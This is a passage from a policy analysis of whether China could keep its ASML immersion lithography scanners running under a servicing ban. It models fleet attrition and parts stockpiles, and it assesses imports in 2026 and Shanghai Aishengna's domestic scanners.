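| 5 nm | 5.2 nm | 5.6 nm | 28nm layers, if each wafer stays on one scanner |

The single-machine column slightly overstates the problem, because two layers printed a few days apart on a slowly drifting scanner share most of the error. This doesn't apply to the between-machines column, so even a small drift would force a 7nm-class line to keep its wafers on particular scanners.

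A scanner that has drifted may still be usable in advanced production. About 12 of the 40 passes on an N+2 wafer tolerate an overlay of 3 or 4 nm, so a fab could use its drifted scanners for those passes and its more accurate ones for the rest. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* notes that a small gain in overlay stability can raise yields across dozens of layers, so a small loss would presumably also lower them.

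Repairs can also damage accuracy. In an article on a reported attempt to take a scanner apart, Asia Times says that removing a single stage without factory calibration can destroy an alignment that field engineers cannot easily restore. The machine may lose its reference points, and recovering them requires software keys from the maker. A fab could therefore install a good replacement part and end up with a scanner that runs around the clock but is accurate enough only for 28nm.

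### Does a scanner need service every six months?

The American Enterprise Institute's figure for how often specialised maintenance occurs, about every six months, comes from CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025). That report attributes it to one unnamed semiconductor manufacturing expert, so the two publications count as a single source.

The figure is plausible for some machines. Cymer's older service interval of 30 billion pulses is equivalent to six months in a busy fab. The interval is nearer a year for scanners with newer lasers, and many of China's machines arrived in 2024 and 2025. Lithos Graphien wrote that immersion scanners often run for months without maintenance, and for much longer before they need a spare part. ASML fits routine maintenance into idle hours, which also suggests many small jobs rather than a big overhaul every six months.

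Six months is also an interval between services, and a scanner that misses one does not stop working that day. CNAS goes further than its expert's figure, saying that only ASML can provide the maintenance and that cutting it off would "significantly degrade" China's fleet in just a year. It doesn't say how much degradation it means or how it arrived at a year.

### A model of a shrinking fleet

A simple model shows how the losses would add up:

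working scanners in year t = starting fleet × (yearly survival rate)^t × availability

The survival rate is the share of scanners that last from one year to the next. Availability starts at the middle case's 95 percent. With a loss of 10 percent a year, the survival rate is 0.9:

343 × 0.9^5 ≈ 203 scanners after five years.

With a loss of 20 percent:

343 × 0.8^5 ≈ 112 scanners.

Availability would probably fall too, because a fab without ASML's engineers would take longer to find faults and get parts. One three-week wait for a part each year takes almost six percentage points off a scanner's availability. The table shows what happens if availability stays at 95 percent and if it falls by five points a year, to 70 percent in year five. It gives the whole fleet's passes in millions a month, assuming each scanner makes 120,000 a month at 95 percent availability.

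| Year | Scanners left, 10% lost a year | Passes, steady availability | Passes, falling availability | Scanners left, 20% lost a year | Passes, steady availability | Passes, falling availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 343 | 41.2 | 41.2 | 343 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| 1 | 309 | 37.0 | 35.1 | 274 | 32.9 | 31.2 |
| 2 | 278 | 33.3 | 29.8 | 220 | 26.3 | 23.6 |
| 3 | 250 | 30.0 | 25.3 | 176 | 21.1 | 17.7 |
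| 4 | 225 | 27.0 | 21.3 | 140 | 16.9 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 203 | 24.3 | 17.9 | 112 | 13.5 | 9.9 |

In the milder case, the fleet loses two-fifths of its passes before falling availability is counted, and well over half once it is. In the harsher case, the fleet keeps only a quarter of its capacity. If the scanners also ran a tenth slower, the fleet would make about a tenth fewer passes than the table shows.

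China could absorb many of these losses because it owns more scanners than it uses. The MATCH Act would exempt existing foreign-owned plants, so suppose that ASML keeps servicing their 40 or so machines and stops servicing the other 303. Chinese-owned fabs need about 105 of those 303 for their present output. If 20 percent were lost each year, 124 would be left after four years and 99 after five. If the remaining scanners were also available less of the time, the fleet would fall below what the fabs need during the fourth year. If 10 percent were lost each year, the fabs would still have more than enough after five years, whether or not availability fell.

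That margin depends on whether the fabs can use the 60 to 119 scanners that may still be in storage. If 119 stayed unused because the fabs couldn't install them without ASML, the fabs would start with 184. Losing 10 percent a year would then leave 109 after five years, which is barely enough, and losing 20 percent a year would leave 94 after three. The fabs would run short sooner if they got fewer passes out of each scanner than in the middle case.

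The model so far treats a scanner as either working or dead. A second rate can stand for the loss of accuracy. Suppose that 10 percent of machines stop each year, and that 15 percent of those still running drift too far for tight 7nm-class layers:

298 × (0.9 × 0.85)^5 ≈ 78 scanners.

Of the 298 machines that could make 7nm-class chips at the start, 176 would still be running after five years, but only 78 would be accurate enough for the tight layers. An N+2 wafer needs about 28 tight passes, so 78 scanners could handle the tight passes for about 330,000 wafers a month. If CXMT needed 55 of the accurate machines for its DRAM, the other 23 could support about 99,000 wafers a month. That is still more than twice SMIC's 7nm-class capacity of 45,000 at the end of 2025, though it would leave little room for China's planned expansion. The 15 percent figure is a guess, with even less evidence behind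 it than the 10 percent figure.

### Stripping some machines to save others

A fab that can't buy a part can take it from another scanner. Suppose that 20 percent of machines break down each year for want of a part, and that the broken ones mostly have different faults. Of every four, the fab strips one and uses its parts to repair the other three. It then loses 5 percent of its fleet a year instead of 20:

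343 × 0.95^5 ≈ 265 scanners after five years, instead of 112.

If each stripped machine yields parts for only one repair, the loss is 10 percent a year and the fleet is back at 203.

Stored machines would make better donors because their parts are new. If Chinese fabs set aside 60 of them at the start and each provided enough parts for three repairs, they would cover 180 repairs. The remaining 283 scanners would suffer about 57 breakdowns a year, so the supply would last slightly more than three years. The fleet would stay at 283 until the end of year three, then fall to about 237 in year four and 189 in year five. Stripping machines early makes the fleet smaller at first but delays its decline.

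None of this works for parts that wear out in every scanner at about the same rate. A laser chamber from an old machine is already partly used. Suppose that 90 of the 303 Chinese-owned scanners are in storage with new chambers, and that the chambers in the other 213 are on average half worn. Together they hold about 197 scanner-years of life, enough to run 105 busy scanners for a little under two years. To run for longer, the fabs would need chambers from outside, from a stockpile or from a Chinese supplier, or they could use the old ones past their rated life.

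Calibration also limits the reuse of parts from other scanners. A hose or a power supply can move between machines without much trouble, but each stage, sensor or lens element has its own pattern of errors, so the scanner that receives it needs a new set of corrections. A fleet repaired with transplanted parts might keep its machine count up while fewer and fewer of those machines remained accurate enough for 7nm-class layers.

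### What the loss rates could really be

Machines that keep their maker's support almost never go out of use. ASML plans to support the PAS 5500, launched in 1991, through 2035 and beyond, according to its *Refurbished systems*. If nine in ten machines survived for 20 years, the yearly loss would be about 0.5 percent. The American Enterprise Institute is therefore nearly right to warn that China's fleet could run indefinitely with servicing.

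For scanners that lose servicing, there are only forecasts. In *Protecting the Foundation*, Chris McGuire (2025), a former White House and State Department official who worked on US export controls, told a House subcommittee that without ASML's servicing China "likely could not continue to operate" its DUV machines, a forecast that gives no timeframe. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* suggested in 2024 that the machines might become inoperable by 2025. CNAS reported that ASML was still servicing scanners in China in December 2025, so that forecast was never tested.

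Lithos Graphien, who has worked with the machines, expected a slower decline. Scanners that lost their parts supply at the end of 2024 would have run "well into 2025 and perhaps beyond", and each would have become "an idle boat anchor" only on a long enough timescale. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* also describes a gradual decline in operating efficiency, yield and utilisation, and predicts that fabs will stockpile spare parts in advance.

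If they are right, the yearly loss rate would not be constant. Few scanners would stop in the first year, while installed parts and spares lasted, and more would stop each year after that. If losses of 20 percent a year began after the first year, 140 scanners would be left after five years instead of 112. If they began after the second year, 176 would be left.

Knowing whether the fabs can still get laser modules would narrow the range more than any of these forecasts does. If a ban covered Cymer and Gigaphoton as well as ASML, and the fabs had no stock of modules, most busy scanners would reach the end of their laser chambers' rated life within 14 months, and a forecast of losing 20 percent a year would be far too optimistic. If the fabs could still get modules, most of the remaining faults would be scattered ones that they could repair with parts from donor machines, and fewer than 10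 percent of scanners might well stop altogether each year. In that case, accuracy would probably decline faster than the number of working scanners, since ASML's software and machine data are harder to replace than a laser chamber.

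## Can Chinese fabs keep the scanners running without ASML?

Chinese fabs could probably keep most of their scanners printing 28nm chips for several years without ASML, but they would struggle to maintain the accuracy that 7nm-class chips need. They already use independent engineers and second-hand parts on some ASML machines. The nearest precedent is October 2022, when American toolmakers pulled out of China's most advanced fabs. Those fabs kept working, but they still had ASML's support. Supporters of a servicing ban expect it to gradually degrade China's scanners, while critics expect it to help China learn to build its own.

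### Independent engineers and second-hand parts

Most of the public information comes from one Financial Times story of 19 December 2025, "China Boosts AI Chip Output by Upgrading Older ASML Machines", which Tom's Hardware summarises in *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. According to the story, SMIC and other state-backed chipmakers had bought wafer stages, optical parts, sensors and control systems on the secondary market over the previous year. Some came from scanners dismantled outside China, and others from suppliers operating in legal grey areas. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated them. The American Enterprise Institute cites the same story, so its remarks about upgraded machines are probably not independent evidence.

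Tom's Hardware gives no overlay, speed or yield figures for any upgraded scanner. Output of AI chips may well have risen, but around 90 new scanners a year were arriving in China at the same time, so the upgrades can't account for all of any increase.

The overlay a process needs is a rough guide to whether an upgrade is worthwhile. The 1980i's matched-machine overlay is 2.5 nm, and the tightest cuts on SMIC's N+3 process need about 2.0 nm. A fab that reduced its 1980i scanners' overlay error by a fifth could therefore share those cuts among several machines instead of sending each wafer back to the same one. A less ambitious goal is to recover accuracy that a scanner has lost with age. According to Tom's Hardware, better stages and sensors can recover some of it, because a worn stage adds vibration and heat drift as well as position errors. This is more plausible than turning a 1980i into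 a 2050i, whose accuracy also depends on ASML's software.

Outside engineers can also damage the scanners. Wccftech's *Chinese Technicians Boldly Tried to Reverse Engineer ASML’s DUV Machines* (2025) reported that technicians broke a scanner while trying to copy it and then called ASML for help. The story is thinly sourced and may not be true. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times disagree about how far reverse engineering can go. One thinks researchers are gradually mastering the key components, while a columnist writing as "Chengwa" lists four serious obstacles, starting with the extreme precision required.

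Finding a fault is often harder than replacing a part. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) describes how ASML keeps its EUV machines running. The company has roughly 10,000 customer-support engineers, who each train for close to a year before working unsupervised. One of them caught a failure early by feeling a barely perceptible warp in a cooling hose, which would have stopped the machine at once if it had burst. Immersion scanners are simpler and engineers have known them for longer, so servicing them should take less of this skill, but it still takes some.

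Chinese fabs could hire ASML's service engineers. If ASML's support staff were spread in proportion to sales, about a fifth of them, or 2,000, would work in China. The real number is probably lower because China has no EUV machines, and many of those engineers look after dry scanners. Still, if only 300 moved to Chinese fabs after a ban, there would be about three for each of the 105 or so scanners that Chinese-owned fabs need for their present output. They would not have ASML's diagnostic software, its supply of parts or the specialists they used to call for help.

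### Spare parts in reserve

Chinese fabs have had plenty of time to prepare. Fortune (2024) reported in April that the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop companies servicing sensitive machines sold before the Dutch export controls took effect. In August, Bloomberg reported that some parts licences might lapse at the end of the year, and Lithos Graphien expected Chinese companies to spend the remaining four months stockpiling key parts. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that fabs have been preparing for a servicing ban with third-party engineers and grey-market parts. The size of any stockpile is not public.

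Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Suppose that the owners of the 303 scanners outside foreign-owned plants each wanted spares worth 5 percent of a machine's price:

303 × €65 million × 0.05 ≈ €1 billion.

That is about an eighth of what China spent on ASML systems in 2025. The 5 percent is an assumption, but a stock three times as large would still cost only about three-eighths of that amount.

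Supply is a bigger problem. Busy scanners in Chinese-owned fabs use about 210 laser chambers a year, or 86 in the MATCH Act's 150-day negotiating period. To build a two-year reserve in that time, the fabs would have to buy 420 chambers on top of the usual 86, almost six times their normal rate. Cymer and Gigaphoton might not be able to make that many, and export officials would notice. The fabs would therefore need to have bought most of a useful reserve before the period began. Stages and sensors wear out less predictably, so a fab would have to guess which ones it will need.

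Intermediaries could supply some parts after a ban. Lithos Graphien says that most spare parts fit both restricted and unrestricted scanners, so enforcement depends on knowing where each part ends up. ASML tracks every machine and could spot a 28nm fab ordering parts for more scanners than it owns. It would have much less control over parts that a dealer takes from a scrapped scanner in another country.

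Russia is a weak precedent for China. A reader's comment under Lithos Graphien's article links to a Dutch news report from September 2024 and says that Russia was still getting ASML spare parts for its older machines, apparently mostly through China. This is poor evidence, but the claim is plausible because old dry scanners are common and dealers trade in them. Immersion scanners seldom reach the second-hand market because fabs keep using them, so probably few are dismantled for parts.

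ASML has also brought some repair work into the country. According to Feng, in *ASML to build reuse-and-repair centre in Beijing despite US-China tech tensions*, the company planned to build a repair centre in Beijing in 2025. A local workshop can repair parts that would otherwise have to be sent to the Netherlands and back, and it trains local staff. But under the MATCH Act, ASML would need US permission to repair parts there for SMIC, so a ban could stop these repairs too.

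The same parts can be used for repairs or upgrades, which makes a partial ban hard to enforce. If an independent engineer replaces a worn stage with one from a newer model, the scanner works again and may also perform better. Tom's Hardware considers repairs and upgrades technically and legally difficult to tell apart, particularly when ASML is not doing the work.

### What happened when American toolmakers left in 2022

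According to McGuire, the US rule of October 2022 led all American companies to stop on-site and remote maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs. YMTC, the flash-memory maker, was one of the first to lose its American engineers.

YMTC did not shut down. It has no reliable public record of monthly output around that time, so outsiders can't tell how much production it lost or for how long. Flash-memory demand also slumped worldwide in late 2022, which would have reduced output even with every engineer in place. According to SpaceWar's report on the House Select Committee's investigation, YMTC was among the top 30 customers of all five leading toolmakers, three of which are American, between 2022 and 2024. That period includes the nine months before the rule, so it doesn't prove that YMTC kept buying from American companies afterwards.

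There is better evidence for SMIC South, which houses China's largest 7nm production line. McGuire, who favours stricter controls and so has no reason to play down their effect, testified that the fab was completely cut off from US technology. Even so, it kept running, added capacity and improved its yields. He attributes this to the equipment and maintenance it still received from allied countries. Companies from those countries still had staff at SMIC and Huawei sites in November 2025.

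The American withdrawal was also less complete than it looked. According to SemiAnalysis, Lam Research could legally sell an advanced Chinese fab an etching chamber from its Malaysian factory that it could not send to China from its US factories, as long as no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. Some support from American companies may therefore have continued through foreign staff, at least until the US tightened its rules on foreign-made equipment in December 2024.

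Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese memory maker, fared much worse when the US put it on its Entity List in 2018. McGuire says the company nearly went out of business. Jinhua had not yet started volume production, so it needed suppliers to install its machines and get them working together, whereas YMTC and SMIC already had working lines and experienced staff. Chinese fabs may have scanners in storage that, like Jinhua's machines, still need to be installed. A servicing ban would probably affect these more than scanners that have been running for years.

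None of these cases showed whether a fab could keep its scanners running without ASML, because American companies don't make immersion scanners and ASML's non-American engineers could keep working. A fab that loses Lam's support for etching can turn to Tokyo Electron of Japan or to Chinese toolmakers, but it has no comparable replacement for ASML. Flash memory is also an easier case than 7nm-class logic because it needs far fewer immersion passes per wafer.

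The 2022 withdrawal shows that Chinese fabs can survive the sudden loss of some foreign engineers, and that one country's ban can shift business to another country's companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that toolmakers outside the US substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese firms as Washington tightened controls on American toolmakers.

### The case for a servicing ban

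The American Enterprise Institute argues that servicing undermines every other restriction. China already has several hundred immersion scanners, and a ban on new sales would leave that capacity in place for as long as ASML maintained it. The CTS report focuses on ending sales. At least one former US export-control official worked on it, according to Epoch Times' *報告：中共囤積ASML曝光機 美應全面禁售* (2026). A sales ban would stop the fleet growing, but only a loss of servicing or parts would shrink it quickly.

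The institute proposes cutting off servicing according to what a machine can do, whoever owns it, so that fabs outside the named companies could not keep advanced scanners in good order. It wants the United States to seek Dutch agreement first and use American law only if that fails. It accepts that the policy would cost ASML revenue, strain relations with the Netherlands and probably bring Chinese retaliation.

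The evidence suggests that maintaining the scanners without ASML would be much harder, but not impossible. Reports of independent engineers replacing and calibrating stages conflict with CNAS's view that only ASML can maintain the scanners. However, Chinese fabs did this work while ASML was still maintaining the rest of the machine, and a fab can take more risks with a scanner when it can still call in the manufacturer.

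Chinese-owned fabs have surplus scanners, so ending servicing is also less likely to cut their output quickly. If servicing ended in late May 2027, they would probably have enough working scanners for their present output until at least 2030, provided they could install the machines in storage and get new laser chambers.

A servicing ban would hurt China's expansion plans before it hurt existing production, because those plans already require more scanners than China has. It would also probably hurt 7nm-class production before 28nm production. Both effects would help limit Huawei's supply of AI processors, even if most of the fleet kept printing 28nm chips.

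The fleet would decline much more slowly under a partial ban, for example if Japanese suppliers kept sending laser modules or ASML could continue routine repairs under licence. Selective licensing under the latest reported compromise on the MATCH Act could come close to what the American Enterprise Institute wants, but only if officials knew which chips each scanner was printing.

### Would ASML's departure give away its technology?

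The strongest objection to a servicing ban from inside the industry is in *Lithography War*, an essay by the lithography engineer @lithos_graphein. The engineer argues that a ban would leave China with about 350 immersion scanners, worth over $25 billion, and no reason to keep them intact. Shanghai Aishengna, the state-owned company developing China's own immersion scanner, could then service them and copy them part by part. The engineer thinks the operating data would be worth even more than the hardware, because ASML uses data from working machines to improve its designs.

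This argument assumes that ASML's presence now stops Chinese companies from taking scanners apart, which is partly true. A fab that let a rival toolmaker dismantle a scanner could lose ASML's support for all its other scanners, and ASML knows where every machine is. A ban would remove that deterrent.

But the deterrent can't be very strong. A scanner costs about €65 million, which is little for a national programme, and China may have dozens in storage. Gilli and colleagues mention reports that, while ASML was still servicing scanners across China, former ASML engineers in a Chinese laboratory reverse-engineered older machines to help build an EUV prototype. Chinese engineers could have had a few machines to study years ago, but a ban would give them access to hundreds, including ones that run every day.

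Keeping hundreds of scanners running could teach a Chinese company things that dismantling a few would not. Gilli and colleagues argue that inspecting or dismantling a machine passes on only a fraction of the knowledge needed to make one, since much of it comes from repeated testing, production failures, debugging and work with suppliers. They therefore doubt that China can copy ASML, and point out that it has not yet caught up even with immersion machines of the late 2000s. But a company that had to keep 300 scanners running would gain that sort of experience, learning which parts fail, which errors matter and what a fab notices first. On this point, the essay's warning is more convincing than a simple fear of copying.

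The claim about data is harder to assess. If ASML protects the data with software and keeps the keys, its departure from China would not unlock the data. Chinese engineers would have more time and fewer reasons to hold back, and a reader of the 2024 ChinaTalk article doubted that software locks would do more than slow them down. They would also have to interpret the data without ASML's help. A record of stage corrections, for example, is much more useful to an engineer who knows how the stage was designed.

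Chinese engineers would learn from repairing old scanners while those machines were losing accuracy, and they would need years to turn those skills into a new product. CNAS, by contrast, predicts that a ban would force Beijing to choose between rescuing old scanners and developing new ones, because China has few top lithography engineers. Emergency repairs would probably take engineers away from new designs in the first couple of years, but what they learned might later make them better designers.

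The essay argues that the US has no need to hurry, since chips made on today's scanners will become obsolete and China is not close to making good scanners of its own. Supporters of a ban worry about the next few years of AI development, when they think even older chips would help China if it made enough of them. Someone who expects AI to matter most in the late 2020s will put more weight on limiting chip output now, and may accept some loss of technology later. The author's employer and commercial interests are unknown, so readers can't tell whether they affect the argument.

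### Would a ban speed up Chinese rivals?

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October 2026 that passing the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, attributes the remark to Reuters. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in publicizing the remark.

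About a fifth of ASML's sales are at stake, so Dassen would have reason to oppose the bill even if it had no effect on Chinese toolmakers. But ASML talks to Chinese fabs constantly and probably knows better than most outsiders how willing they are to try a local scanner.

Supporters of the ban reply that China is already trying as hard as it can. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* quotes the official roadmap for Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that long predates the US controls of 2022. The roadmap called for domestic immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The House Select Committee on the CCP concludes that limiting sales would not change Beijing's goals, and adds that Chinese toolmakers may already be receiving as much money as they can use. These are good reasons to think a ban would not make Beijing want domestic scanners more than it does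 now.

Chinese fab managers care about yield and delivery dates, so while ASML will sell and maintain scanners, switching to an untested Chinese one is a commercial risk with little reward. @lithos_graphein points out that Nikon makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's and still can't get them into advanced fabs. If ASML had to leave, fabs could no longer avoid that risk by staying with ASML, and Chinese toolmakers would gain customers who had to make their machines work. Dassen's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about demand from fabs than as one about government ambition.

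Figures from China's chip industry association, reported by Tom's Hardware, offer some support. Domestic equipment rose from about 10 percent of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2022 to 35 percent in 2025. The share passed 40 percent in etching and thin-film deposition, where US controls had restricted leading American suppliers. In lithography, where ASML could still sell many of its machines, it was only 18 percent, mostly equipment for older chips and packaging.

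The pattern fits Dassen's claim, but lithography is also harder than etching. Difficulty matters in measuring equipment too, where Chinese suppliers reached only 25 percent even though KLA, the American market leader, faced the same restrictions as the etching companies. Losing a foreign supplier seems to help local companies most when they already have a product that nearly works.

Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, argues that continued servicing by American and allied companies speeds up China's development of new immersion scanners. One possible reason is that a toolmaker needs a working fab to test its machine. If a new Chinese scanner prints a single layer of a wafer and well-maintained foreign equipment does everything else, errors are easy to trace to the new machine. Testing would take longer if the other equipment were failing too.

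Chinese toolmakers also still need foreign parts. Tom's Hardware reports that they import many of the critical components for their immersion scanners from Japan, and that delays at suppliers there have held back production this year. The MATCH Act has brought these toolmakers new customers, but it also treats them as covered facilities, so it could cut off their supply of foreign parts.

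## Can new machines, imported or Chinese-made, raise the ceiling?

Imports could raise the ceiling quickly, but Chinese-made scanners will probably add little before about 2030. Around 50 more immersion scanners seem to be reaching China in 2026, enough for the immersion work on another 150,000 7nm-class wafers a month. The only known Chinese producer plans to make about 25 machines by the end of 2027. If each did a third as much work as an ASML 1980i, the 25 would do the work of about eight imported scanners.

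### How many scanners ASML is sending in 2026

ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners worldwide this year, about as many as in 2025. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told analysts in July that China would account for about 20 percent of total net sales, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). China will probably receive about 50 of the scanners, down from 89 in 2025. That is about twice the 26 it would receive if its share of scanners matched its share of sales.

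ASML's total net sales include EUV machines, which China can't buy, and servicing, of which it buys a smaller share. ASML expects EUV sales to grow by more than 45 percent this year and service and upgrade sales by more than 30 percent, so China's share of the total would shrink even if its fabs bought as many scanners as before.

Tom's Hardware compares the 20 percent with 33 percent for 2025, but the 33 percent is a share of system sales, which exclude servicing. In 2024 China's share of system sales was 41 percent, while Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog Fueled Surge* (2026) gives its share of total revenue as 36 percent. China's share of total revenue in 2025 would be about 29 percent.

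Spending gives a better estimate. ASML forecasts total sales of €43 to €45 billion for 2026. The two 2024 percentages imply that Chinese customers spent about €1.3 billion on servicing that year, so assume €1.5 billion now:

0.20 × 44 ≈ €8.8 billion; 8.8 − 1.5 = €7.3 billion on new systems.

That is only a tenth less than the €8.1 billion China spent on systems in 2025. Dassen expected sales of non-EUV systems to grow by about 25 percent, which would take DUV sales from €12.0 billion to about €15 billion. China would account for about 49 percent of those sales, and the same share of 130 scanners is about 63.

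The estimate of 63 immersion scanners is probably too high. ASML is shipping no more immersion scanners than last year, so much of the growth must come from dry scanners, whose shipments Dassen said had risen markedly. He also said Chinese demand came mainly from mainstream logic, which uses many dry scanners. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China took a majority of ASML's dry scanners in both 2023 and 2024, but it reports a majority of immersion scanners only for 2024. If Chinese fabs spend €4 billion of the €7.3 billion on dry scanners and measuring tools, the remaining €3.3 billion would buy about 50 immersion scanners at €65 million each.

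| Method | Immersion scanners to China in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 20% of 130 | 26 |
| China's share of DUV spending | 63 |
| Same, with more spent on dry scanners | 50 |
| Same, if China makes up only 16% of sales | 38 |

The last row is included because China is running behind the forecast. China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half, and TrendForce puts its second-quarter share at 14 percent, five points lower than in the first quarter. If ASML's first-quarter sales were close to the second quarter's €9.3 billion, China would have to account for about 23 percent of sales in the second half to reach 20 percent for the year. Some of the 50 will also go to foreign-owned plants.

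### Whether imports can continue

Some future imports may be a model that needs no Dutch licence. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) describes an April 2026 letter from the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Moolenaar warned that ASML planned to start shipping the NXT:1965i to China by the end of the year, and asked Rubio to press the Dutch to treat it no more leniently than the 1980i.

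Moolenaar is right about the gap in the rules, since the 1965Ci's overlay falls just outside the Dutch limit. The evidence for the shipments is weaker. It comes from a press report of an analyst's forecast in January, not from ASML, and Moolenaar gave no number of machines. He also overstated what the machine can do, since it could print the tightest N+2 layers only if each wafer kept returning to the same scanner. But its overlay is good enough for 28nm chips, so a fab could put 1965Ci scanners on its 28nm lines and move its 1980i machines to 7nm-class work.

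Nikon, the other foreign supplier, can't add much. It sold 11 immersion scanners worldwide in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next, according to Tom's Hardware.

ASML (2026) plans to increase its immersion capacity by 30 percent in 2027, to about 170 machines a year, and is looking into another 30 percent for 2028. If China kept buying 50 a year, by about 2029 it would have the 480 to 520 scanners that its 2030 plans require. If the MATCH Act became law this month and stopped sales in late May 2027, five more months of buying at the 2026 rate would add only about 20 machines, though fabs would have a strong incentive to order faster.

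### Shanghai Aishengna

On 27 July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. The next day Reuters, citing one unnamed source, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group (Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*).

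Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital from two state-owned shareholders. It has no website. Potkin's source said it had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), and corporate records show it shares an address with Yuliangsheng.

SMEE, the older of the two, was founded in 2002 to build Chinese lithography machines. Its commercial success has been in simpler tools for chip packaging, a business it has since spun off. Raaijmakers reports that industry insiders rate those tools highly. SMEE has done much worse with the scanners that print the chips themselves. In December 2025 it won a 110 million yuan government contract for a scanner with 110 nm resolution and 15 nm overlay. The 28nm immersion scanner associated with it has never reached a production line, and state media deleted a claim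 that the scanner was finished.

Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022, is an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. SMIC has been testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner since September 2025 and hoped to use it in production from 2027. The Financial Times compared the machine with ASML's 2008 NXT:1950i, designed for 32nm-class chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'* concludes that even if SMIC gets the machine working at 28nm by 2027, chips below 10nm would need a redesigned scanner and several more years.

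It isn't clear how many Chinese-made machines the fabs already have. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered its first five, while The Information's sources expected deliveries later in the year. Yuliangsheng had reportedly sent three test machines to fabs by late 2025, so the reports may include some of the same scanners. Nobody has published a speed or overlay figure for any of them. Raaijmakers doubts that an unknown company could suddenly build a production-worthy scanner, and thinks the five are most likely working prototypes.

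### Parts from abroad

According to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026), most of the machines' components are Chinese, some critical ones come from Japan, and delays at local suppliers have held back output this year. A later article on the same site seems to place the delays in Japan. The earlier account is probably right because it is closer to The Information's report. If so, the delays should ease as Chinese suppliers gain experience, whereas a shortage of Japanese parts could get worse with the next round of export controls.

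Lasers and lenses are the most likely weak points, though no public source identifies the Japanese parts. Beijing RSLaser has a prototype laser that produces 4,000 pulses a second, for machines that print 90nm and 65nm chips. ASML's immersion scanners use lasers that produce up to 6,000. If each pulse carried the same energy, the slower laser would take 50% longer to expose a wafer, and a scanner rated at 275 wafers per hour would process about 220.

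A Chinese scanner would still need a track and resist. Tokyo Electron held 89 percent of the track market in 2022, and the Chinese maker Kingsemi has reached only 28nm-class machines. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the immersion resist market. The MATCH Act would also restrict supplies of both to SMIC and CXMT.

### Why a working scanner may not be productive

A machine that prints a clean test wafer at low speed can print a defective one at high speed, because bubbles, droplets and positioning errors all get worse with speed. ASML needed years to get rid of these defects after building its first immersion prototypes. Chinese engineers can now learn from ASML's patents which solutions worked, but they still have to make one work at high speed on their own stage.

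Raaijmakers guesses that a Chinese scanner today would process only a handful of wafers an hour. He puts the commercial minimum at around 100, and ASML's fastest immersion scanners exceed 300. He bases his guess on experience of how these machines develop, not on a measurement, and the real figure could be several times higher.

A Chinese-made scanner must be reliable as well as fast. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) that it was very difficult to build immersion machines that could run around the clock for a year and still make commercial sense. The scanner also has to match the ASML machines that print the wafer's other layers, since no fab will start with a line entirely of Chinese scanners.

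A fab has little room for error when it adds a Chinese scanner to an advanced line. Suppose scanners limit the output of a 7nm-class line, and the fab moves one of the 40 passes on each wafer to a Chinese machine. Its ASML scanners then have 39 passes to do per wafer and can process 2.6 percent more wafers. But if the Chinese machine's defects ruin more than 2.5 percent of the chips, the fab ends up with fewer good chips than before. On a 28nm wafer with 12 immersion passes, the break-even loss is about 8 percent, which is a good reason to start with older chips. HotHardware also suggests DRAM and support chips as possible uses for machines that trail ASML's in performance and reliability.

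Korean experts cited in *China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms* (2026), an agency summary of a Korea Herald report, expect yield and speed testing to take two to three years. On that schedule, machines delivered in late 2026 would be ready for volume production between late 2028 and late 2029. The experts put initial yields at 10 to 20 percent and consider 90 percent necessary for profitable mass production.

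Chinese fabs have a new reason to put up with this. Since the end of 2025, the government has required them to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. They can meet the quota with etching and cleaning tools, so the rule doesn't force them to use Chinese scanners on important layers. Still, Aishengna will probably have enough customers.

### When could a Chinese scanner make 7nm-class chips?

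The most careful public forecast came out in June, a month before the Aishengna news. In it, the AI Futures Project estimated when Chinese immersion scanners capable of 7nm-class production would enter large-scale commercial use. It started from a comparable point in China's development and added the number of years that each stage had taken ASML or the wider industry.

| Method | Stage in industry history | Years taken | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
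|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, early | First DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7nm (2018) | 30 | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
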